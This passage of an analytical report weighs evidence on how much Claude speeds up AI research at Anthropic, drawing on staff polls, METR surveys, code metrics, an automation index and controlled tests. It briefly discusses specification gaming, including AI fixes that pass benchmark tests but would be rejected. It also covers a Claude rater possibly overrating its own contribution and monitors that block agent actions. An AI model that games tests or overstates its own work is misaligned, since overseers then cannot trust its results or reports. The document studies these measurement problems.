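An error of that size would greatly change these estimates. A fourfold speedup saves 75% of the time a job takes. If the true saving were 40 points smaller, at 35%, the speedup would be only about 1.5 times. A twelvefold speedup saves about 92%, and the same correction would reduce it to about twofold. For large speedups, even a modest misjudgement of the time saved can change the multiple several times over. Nobody knows whether the correction applies to people with much better models and far more practice than people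 had in early 2025, and METR finds it difficult to say how much surveys exaggerate.

Comparing their speed with and without AI has probably become harder for staff. One Anthropic employee said in June that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Someone in that position has to remember how fast they used to be, and may now take on tasks they have never done by hand. Reliance on AI also complicates controlled trials. In a newer trial by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains.

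Even someone who judges the time perfectly can give a misleading answer, because Claude changes which tasks people do. METR distinguishes two ways of calculating a speedup. The first measures how much faster people now finish the tasks they would have done without AI. The second compares how long people spend on the tasks they actually do with AI to how long those tasks would have taken by hand. The second gives a higher number because people do more of the tasks that AI has made faster.

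METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the working week building a small website with AI. By hand it would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the academic has done 156 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, a speedup of 3.9. But without AI the academic would have spent the four hours on ordinary work instead of a website, and so gains only if the website is worth more than four hours of that work.

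In a real example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If supervising Claude took the engineer a month, the speedup would be 48-fold. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it would be odd to say Claude saved four years of work.

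METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys tend to use the second method. The March question asked for something closer to the first, since it covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. But respondents could still count extra tasks within a project, such as a tenth version of a graph, and someone answering quickly on Slack may not notice the restriction.

### METR's survey of speed and value

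METR tried to measure this gap in a survey published in May 2026. Between February and April, it asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, about both the speed and the value of their work. METR defined value as whatever the workers, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. One question was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace that person.

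METR designed the third question, about the fraction of the value that people would have produced without AI, as the inverse of the one about months. Someone whose month of work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half as much. But the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. People evidently don't have an exact figure in mind, and the wording affects the one they give.

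The survey covered roughly the same months as Anthropic's March poll, and its median speed gain of threefold is not far below Anthropic's fourfold. Some of the difference could be real, since Anthropic's researchers already had Mythos Preview in March and METR found that heavier AI users reported larger gains. If the ratio between speed and value were the same at Anthropic as in the survey, a fourfold gain in speed would correspond to a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value, and a twelvefold gain to a 5.6- to 8-fold gain. This conversion is crude. It may overcorrect the March figure, since the March question already tried to exclude extra projects, and it doesn't correct for people misjudging how long work takes.

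METR also examined seven people who had given answers of ten or more to at least two of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of the agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It could not judge the last two. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and these cases don't prove that a tenfold gain is impossible. But METR did not clearly confirm any of the seven claims, which is a reason to be careful with a poll whose average is 12.

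METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. They may have corrected for the overestimates in METR's earlier trial, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, knowing about the bias lowers people's estimates, and most people overestimate even when asked about value.

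METR recruited survey participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer, so the estimate of 1.4 to 2 times is unreliable for technical workers in general. The difference between the speed and value estimates is more trustworthy than either estimate, because the same people answered both kinds of question.

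### What the rise shows

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 people at Anthropic | Productivity gain from Claude | 1.5 times |
| Early 2026 | Fewer than 20 people at Anthropic | Gain with Opus 4.6 | About 2 times |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers (METR) | Speed; value | Median 3 times; 1.4 to 2 times |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic researchers | Output with Mythos Preview | Median about 4 times |
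| October 2026 | Anthropic staff on Slack | Speed with the best internal model | Average about 12 times |

The change between polls is a reliable measure of growth in uplift only if staff exaggerate by the same factor each time. If everyone exaggerated by a factor of two in both March and October, the true figures would be two and six, and uplift would still have tripled.

But the exaggeration has probably grown. As models improve, people take on more tasks they would once have skipped, and have less recent experience of working without AI to compare with. Part of the rise between March and October may also be because the question changed from output to speed, and perhaps because the reported figure changed from a median to a mean.

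METR's survey is easier to compare across years because the same people answered the same question about each year. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. This rise is much slower than the one in Anthropic's polls. But the comparison relies on people's memory of the year before, and the survey doesn't cover the models that Anthropic's staff had by October.

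The polls support the conclusion that Anthropic's staff found the models of October considerably more helpful than those of March. The reported gain is large, and it is consistent with the shift to agents that work for hours at a time. But the polls can't show whether uplift grew by half or tripled. Cotra notes that the answer of 12 fits well with a separate calculation, which suggests that researchers would need an uplift of around ten for AI to double the pace of progress. That gives the figure some support, but Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and a loose poll can't do much to confirm it.

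METR suggests that companies wanting a better estimate ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may give less biased answers than the person doing the work. METR would also like to repeat its survey with the same respondents, and inside AI companies.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and partly because most of the benefit goes to the employer. It therefore proposes asking employers as well, and taking the tools away from some people for a month. If the October poll were right, Anthropic would lose eleven months of work at the old pace for each researcher who went without Claude for a month.

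## What records of code and research work show

Code and session logs record work as it happens, so they don't depend on how well people remember working without Claude, as staff polls do. But almost all the public totals come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind them.

### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic's engineers merge a finished change to a program by adding it to the company's shared codebase. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

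That figure covers lines that went into production, the systems in everyday use. Anthropic calls it conservative because its attribution method misses some of what Claude wrote, and because the remaining lines include code that no person typed, such as files that ordinary software generates. The company's leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. A researcher may write a script to test one idea and never merge it, so the measured figure probably misses much of the code behind experiments.

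The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much more people get done. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of code with little value. If an engineer who used to write 100 useful lines still writes them but now also merges 900 unneeded lines from Claude, Claude has written 90% of the code without making the engineer more productive.

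The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day has also grown. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. According to Kwa, the average contributor merged 2.5 times the earlier amount in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

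Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold rise as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Kwa uses 2021–2024. Output was flat until 2025, so choosing 2024 or 2021–2024 makes little difference. Including 2025 would raise the baseline a little, so an eightfold rise over it would be a larger increase.

Anthropic also attributes the rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is a mean, total code divided by the number of contributors. A few people running many agents could account for a good part of the rise. A contributor is anyone who has written code for the company in the past year, so a salesperson who merges one small tool counts and probably lowers the average.

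If engineers now merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much as an engineer used to merge in total. That is hard to reconcile with employees saying they have stopped writing code. Either software generated much of the remainder automatically, or Claude's true share is well above 80%. At 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times the old amount. This supports Anthropic's view that its measurement of Claude's share is conservative.

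Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." It adds that it doesn't reward staff for how many lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the total.

More prolific new employees could also have raised the average. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, which is some evidence against this explanation. Their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the tools. The models were improving during the same months, and someone starting a project that needs a lot of code has an extra reason to start using a coding agent.

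### Whether the code is any good

Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence that Claude's code works, the company reports that staff have corrected Claude, redirected it or taken over from it less and less often for a year, even on the most complex tasks.

A falling correction rate could mean that the code is getting better or that people are reading less of it. Anthropic's own employment study found that people can't keep up with everything their agents produce. To separate these explanations, someone would need to review random samples of merged code from each period with equal care.

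Anthropic relies on its staff's opinions to judge how readable Claude's code is. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026, though not all agreed. Anthropic expected Claude's code to be better than human code within a year.

An automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before an engineer can merge it. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website. Experienced engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is useful. But a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug, so the result is hard to judge without the rate of false alarms.

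### Success on open-ended problems

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds in its employees' sessions. It sorts the sessions into trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In one such case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

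This is impressive, and crashes like this one hold up research. But although nobody knew the cause, anyone could tell when the problem was solved, because the jobs would stop crashing. If many of the successful sessions were like this, the 76% is mainly evidence about difficult engineering and diagnosis, not about messier work such as choosing a research direction.

A Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The judge could therefore pass a plausible but wrong answer if the user did not notice the mistake, and it cannot account for bugs that appear weeks later.

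A lenient judge would inflate the reported success rates, but not necessarily the improvement. If the judge wrongly passed one in five failed sessions both times, the reported rise from 26% to 76% over six months would mean a true rise from 7.5% to 70%. That is about 62 points, more than the 50 Anthropic reported. Leniency could explain the rise only if the judge had become much more lenient, perhaps because newer models describe their failures more persuasively.

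The tasks have also changed, and Anthropic warns that this can cause short-term swings in the success rate. People may give a better model harder problems, which would hide some of its progress. They may also learn which problems it handles well and do the rest themselves.

Even with a 76% success rate, a researcher who hands over ten open-ended problems can expect two or three failures, and has to check all ten results unless the failures are obvious.

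### From eight times the code to research uplift

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much uplift an eightfold rise in code implies. He started by assuming that each new line of code is as useful and as compact as a line from before 2025, that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

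The simplest model, described earlier, gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. It fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. This number measures how easily extra code can replace other work, such as thinking and talking to colleagues. Kwa therefore tries a more general model in which σ can vary, from the lowest value, where more code is useless without more of the other work, to the highest, where either can fully replace the other.

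Take σ = 0.5, which makes code a poor replacement for other work. A researcher used to spend four hours of an eight-hour day coding and four on everything else. In Kwa's model, Claude now makes coding about 23 times as fast. Because more code is of limited use by itself, the researcher cuts coding to about 1.4 hours, which still yields eight times as much code as before. The other 6.6 hours go to everything else, 1.66 times as much time as before. At this value of σ, the two combine as follows:

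uplift = 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66) ≈ 2.75

If σ = 3, code replaces other work very well, and the researcher spends 95% of the day coding. Producing eight times as much code in that time requires coding to be only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07. The uplift is almost the same in both cases, despite the very different working days, because the amount of code is known and more time spent coding therefore implies a smaller increase in coding speed.

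The estimate stays within about 3% of 2.83 when σ is between 0.5 and 2. Kwa attributes this stability to a mathematical coincidence. The estimate is least sensitive to σ when code output has grown by e², or about 7.4 times, which is close to the 8-fold growth used here.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of the working day that researchers spent coding before AI. In the simplest model, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of that share, so a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3. The uplift falls below two if the share was less than a third. Kwa says a thorough analysis should vary the share.

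He also argues from the rise in code that other work can't be a strict bottleneck. Researchers could at most have doubled the time they spent on other work, so if extra code were useless without a matching amount of that work, they would at most have doubled their code. They produced eight times as much, so he concludes that extra code must have been worth something. But this argument assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. Someone who doubts that code can replace good ideas could conclude from the same numbers that much of the new code isn't very useful.

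### How the estimate could fall below two

In the models so far, AI speeds up all code equally. Kwa thinks it helps less with high-stakes code, such as code for a large experiment, than with small scripts. In one version, half of researchers' coding time used to go to low-stakes code, and AI makes that code 23 times as fast but high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then about 2.5. It ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the splits that Kwa finds plausible.

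AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's early 2025 trial added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI as when they could not (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Claude's code is longer by the same factor, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. AI was already writing most of the code by the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. Kwa has the impression that newer models are not much wordier, so he concludes that the further growth, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, is mostly real. This is a good argument, but he concedes that it could fail if researchers have become too busy to read and trim the code.

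A bigger difficulty is code that works but adds little. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram every dependency between a project's tasks, and to redo a whole statistical analysis for one small check. Kwa suggests that if AI makes such code less than 25 times as fast to write, and people choose to spend an hour on it rather than on their main code, it must be at least a twenty-fifth as valuable as the main code they would have written by hand. This reasoning fails if people write the code for fun, which Kwa also considers possible.

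Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than two, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The total could be higher, because AI may also help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest model's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

The conclusion is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it. Nate Rush agreed that an uplift of two was plausible, but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That leaves roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 in the simplest model. Rush also worried more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

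| Assumption | Uplift from coding |
|---|---|
| Code is a poor replacement for other work (σ = 0.5) | 2.75 |
| The simplest model (σ = 1) | 2.83 |
| Code replaces other work very well (σ = 3) | 3.07 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, with code 1.8 times as wordy | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| The simplest model with Rush's corrections | About 1.6 |

The table shows that the choice of economic model matters much less than the value of the extra code. If researchers spent about half their time coding, a reasonable estimate is that coding agents gave an uplift of between 1.6 and 3 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its researchers divide their time and having people rate a sample of old and new code for usefulness.

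An uplift above two is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Research also needs chips, so each person's output would have to more than double for the pace to double. Kwa guesses that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, while Redwood Research guesses about 5.

### The share of research that Claude leads

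Lines of code also don't show who was in charge of the work. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* tracking automation directly, since benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI does in practice. They suggested measures including the share of research spending that goes to capital, which would rise if companies paid for computation instead of people.

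In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which it describes as a measure of how far AI, rather than people, is building the next version of itself. Press coverage focused on the figure in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* by Campbell (2026). The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The index adapts a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, explains that Claude leads a piece of work when it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured had reached at least the level below, called "AI collaborates", and none had reached full autonomy.

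"Leads" is therefore a misleading word for it. A manager who leads a project usually decides what the project is for, but Claude can count as leading even when a researcher sets the goal and watches the result. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes a concern that AI at this level will make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But the definition doesn't require Claude to make such decisions, so the 26% is not the share of research directions that Claude chose.

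The 26% also doesn't measure uplift. If the work Claude leads took people no time, and everything else took as long as before, the uplift would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Any larger gain would have to come from the work on which Claude only collaborates.

The share could rise without Claude taking over any work from people. Suppose people led 100 projects in February and Claude led none. If people led the same 100 in August, and Claude led 35 small projects that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude's share would be 26%. Claude has done this kind of work at Anthropic, such as the 800 fixes in April. An index that tracked a fixed set of tasks over time would avoid this problem.

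It also matters whether the index weights work by number of tasks, human effort or compute. 杨 reports that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute overall, but about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. If both percentages refer to the same pool of chips, AI-driven R&D used at most about half of that pool, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the pool.

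### Claude as a rater

Claude may supply most of the ratings behind the index, as it does for success in coding sessions. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the reported share will be too high.

The low figure for February partly addresses the concern that the rater was labelling ordinary collaboration as leadership at random. The same rater, using the same standard, put the leadership share below 1% in February, so its rate of such errors then must also have been below 1%. A constant error rate of that size can't account for the 26% share in August.

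But errors are most likely in borderline cases, and there were probably many more of those by August. A rater that wrongly promoted one borderline case in three would add less than one point to February's share if 2% of the work was borderline then. If 45% was borderline in August, the same rater would add 15 points, and the true share would be 11%, not 26%. Claude's role would still have grown greatly in six months, but more than half of the August figure would be error.

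People could test for this by rating a sample of the same work without seeing Claude's answers. The sample should include many cases near the line between collaborating and leading, because high agreement on mostly easy cases would prove little. Even if the human raters agreed with Claude, they might be giving it too much credit for the same reasons, such as a well-written summary of what it had done. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the index and its other measures from inside the company, which would be a better check than more ratings from Claude.

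Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data from the index to forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Almost any simple extrapolation has Claude leading most of the work by mid-2027. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August passes 50% in February 2027, and an S-shaped curve through the same two figures reaches about 92% by that month.

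The forecast of nearly full automation is much weaker. None of the measured work was fully autonomous in August, so there was no growth at that level to extrapolate. The forecast assumes that Claude will move from leading under supervision to working without supervision at a similar pace, although this would require Claude to take over the choices people still make. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

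### Thirty thousand agents

According to 杨, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. That is not equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers, because agents hand parts of their work to other agents. Wheatley describes a single agent delegating dozens of tasks. If every agent that a person started had launched 24 others, 30,000 agents would represent 1,200 requests from people.

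An agent can also be running without making progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The figure is a share of delays, so if a session stood still for a tenth of its length, waiting for people would account for 8% of it. Still, the amount of work done would grow more slowly than the number of agents, because new agents would need attention from the same people.

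The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and automatic monitors blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. 杨 cautions that this rate covers only what the monitors stopped, so it doesn't measure how often the agents made mistakes or did something dangerous. The monitors would probably not block an agent for running a badly designed experiment, for example.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that the median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. This fits Kwa's model in which code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers who can code faster spend less of the day coding and more on everything else. But the figure covers all of Anthropic's staff, and a company that is hiring quickly may need more meetings anyway.

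## What controlled tests show about Claude as a researcher

Comparisons based on Anthropic's records involve different work in different months. A controlled test fixes the task and the scoring in advance, so that two models, or a model and a person, attempt the same thing. But the task needs a score, and much research doesn't have one.

### Making training code faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The rewritten program has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times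 as fast.

A program that took 100 minutes would take 33 minutes after Opus 4's changes and just under 2 after Mythos Preview's. Opus 4 had already found about two thirds of the total saving. The later gains were probably harder to find, since obvious waste tends to be removed first.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52x figure as a speedup in real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already spent a long time optimising the code that trains a company's main models, so Claude might speed it up by only a few per cent. Anthropic considers comparisons between models, and with a person working on the same code, more informative than the multiple.

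The comparison with a person is rougher than the one between models. Anthropic says how long a researcher would need to reach 4. It doesn't say how far the same researcher could get in a month, how long Claude worked, or how much computation Claude used. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this kind of work. That could mean that Claude is much faster than a person or that no person could match its result, and the test supports the first claim better.

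The multiple also doesn't show whether Claude had new ideas or adjusted existing ones very well, so someone has to read the code to find out. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar challenge from outside Anthropic, in which models try to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly made minor changes to an earlier record-holder's solution. Much of their gain came from training for 9 to 9.75 passes through the data instead of 10.5, which shortens the training by only 7% to 14%. Claude Fable, a more capable public model, introduced new ideas.

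Specification gaming means scoring well by exploiting the wording of a task instead of doing what its author wanted. Correctness checks catch some of this, but code can pass every check and still be unacceptable. METR's *研究笔记*, a Chinese-language list of its research notes, includes a March 2026 finding about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

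### An open problem in AI safety

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

The project had a convenient scale. At the bottom was the performance of the weak supervisor on its own, and at the top was the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method closed:

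share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that closed 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that closed 97% would score 79.4%.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and tried again. Anthropic writes that the agents designed every experiment themselves. The interviews didn't settle whether Claude contributes ideas or only carries out other people's, but this project is good evidence that it can contribute them.

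But this was an uneven comparison of skill, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week would have put in about 80. The people might have closed much more of the gap in ten weeks. For a company, the comparison still favours the agents, since their computation cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, and many of them could work at once.

The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation, because a company tests ideas on small models to use them on large ones. One possible explanation is that the agents, after hundreds of hours of searching for a higher score, found a method that suited the test unusually well. If so, people would have to find out which of the agents' discoveries were worth using.

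People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Few open problems have a known floor and ceiling for performance and a reliable way to measure progress between them, so finding one that does, or reworking a vague problem until it does, was a substantial part of the research.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's third test concerns judgement. The company looked through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended questions, such as why a model had done badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

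The judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview in April was 64%. With 129 moments, the 95% confidence interval around 64% runs from about 56% to 72%, so Mythos Preview's majority is unlikely to be luck. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the interval for the 13-point rise would run from about 1 to 25 points if the two models' results were independent.

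The choice of moments makes the 64% look more impressive than it is. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, and it says this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Together, these results give a rough estimate of how often Mythos Preview would win overall. Suppose it wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% of the time otherwise. It would then win more than half of all decisions only if more than 68% of them were detours. Anthropic's researchers presumably take detours less often than that. If a quarter of their decisions were detours, the model would win 31% of the time.

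The 127 strong moves also tested whether the judge simply favours other Claude models. It evidently doesn't always favour them, though it may still have a milder preference. Another problem is that the judge knew the ending, so it could see that the researcher's detour had wasted time. Nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge couldn't see any flaws that would have emerged only in practice.

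The test is still useful for comparing models, since they were all tested on the same moments. It also suggests that it makes sense to ask Claude for a second opinion when an investigation seems to be going nowhere. But the test covers decisions like what to check next when a training run crashes, not the much larger decision of what to study for the next three months.

### Why trials without AI became harder

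None of these tests measures uplift, because none compares the same researcher's work with and without Claude. The obvious way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR could no longer rely on its version of this method.

In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval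 from 15% less to 9% more.

Taken at face value, these are speedups of only about 1.2 and 1.04. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because a growing share of developers avoided the trial rather than do half of their work without AI, even for pay, and many who took part held back tasks for the same reason. One developer left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, because they might be randomly assigned to be done without it.

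Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a speedup of 2. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial would measure 40 hours against 36, a speedup of 1.1. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

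METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. But in the example, two tasks in ten account for nearly all of AI's benefit. The developers who did not take part may also have been the heaviest users of AI, whose experience is most relevant to Anthropic.

METR partly caused the refusals by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran agents also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they often did something else while they waited. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

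Even without these refusals, a single trial can mislead. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the first trial, assuming that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat could have found anything from AI cutting task time by 55% to AI almost tripling it. The original slowdown was therefore weak evidence about developers in general, even before the models improved.

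A trial inside Anthropic would probably face stronger resistance, since some employees have not written code by hand for months. METR's suggested alternatives include shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same task. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies and found interest in a similar idea, a library of standard tasks, which is one of the solutions the paper describes.

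### Two models on the same task

METR piloted the fixed-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which all participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose.) METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's final level after about 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

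This design avoids the worst problem of the earlier trials. Every participant had an AI model, so nobody had to go back to working by hand, and nobody could hold back the tasks where AI helps most. The result is also better evidence about uplift than a test of Claude working alone, because the participants did the work with the models.

However, the 1.8 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with having no AI. To calculate the speedup over working by hand, METR would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps with this script, which the pilot alone can't show. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made them 3 times as fast, the figure for Fable 5 would be 5.4.

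The comparison does give some idea of how quickly uplift can grow. Anthropic discussed Opus 4.6 in its February risk report, and developers were using Fable 5 by June. If Fable 5 had the same advantage over Opus 4.6 in all research work, uplift would have nearly doubled in about four months. That would make the large rise in Anthropic's staff polls easier to believe.

But there is little reason to expect the same advantage on every task. Speeding up a script is close to the task on which Claude improved so much in Anthropic's own test, and anyone can check the result with a timer. The 1.8 also counts active human time, so the calendar time saved may differ if people have to wait for agents or chips. METR presented the work as a trial of the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research posts, so the figure is best treated as a first estimate.

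A study of everyday programming also gives a reason for caution. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes the study, by Yining Hua of Harvard. On 12 June an American export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks developers who had used it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. The article reports that they merged work at almost the same rate, and that starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference than switching to a better one.

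The two results can both be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the developers may have lost less than the pilot's participants gained. Merging also depends on how quickly colleagues review the code, and two and a half weeks is a short time to notice a change. Hua's study is observational and covers developers in general, so it can't establish how much a better model helps researchers at Anthropic. But it illustrates how a large gain on one task can fail to show up in finished work.

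### The parts of research without a good test

The code-optimisation test and METR's pilot cover the middle of the research cycle: writing code, running it and measuring the result. Anthropic's safety project also includes forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and the next-step test covers small decisions during an investigation. Claude does not decide in any of them which weakness of a model deserves attention, how to define success, or whether a result from a small model is reliable enough to justify an expensive training run.

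Public benchmarks have similar gaps. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a useful research skill, but the paper already supplies the question, the method and the answer.

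METR found the same kind of progress when it tested Mythos 5.2 in September, judging it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a budget-limited version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI R&D, but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of these findings before METR approved the final text.

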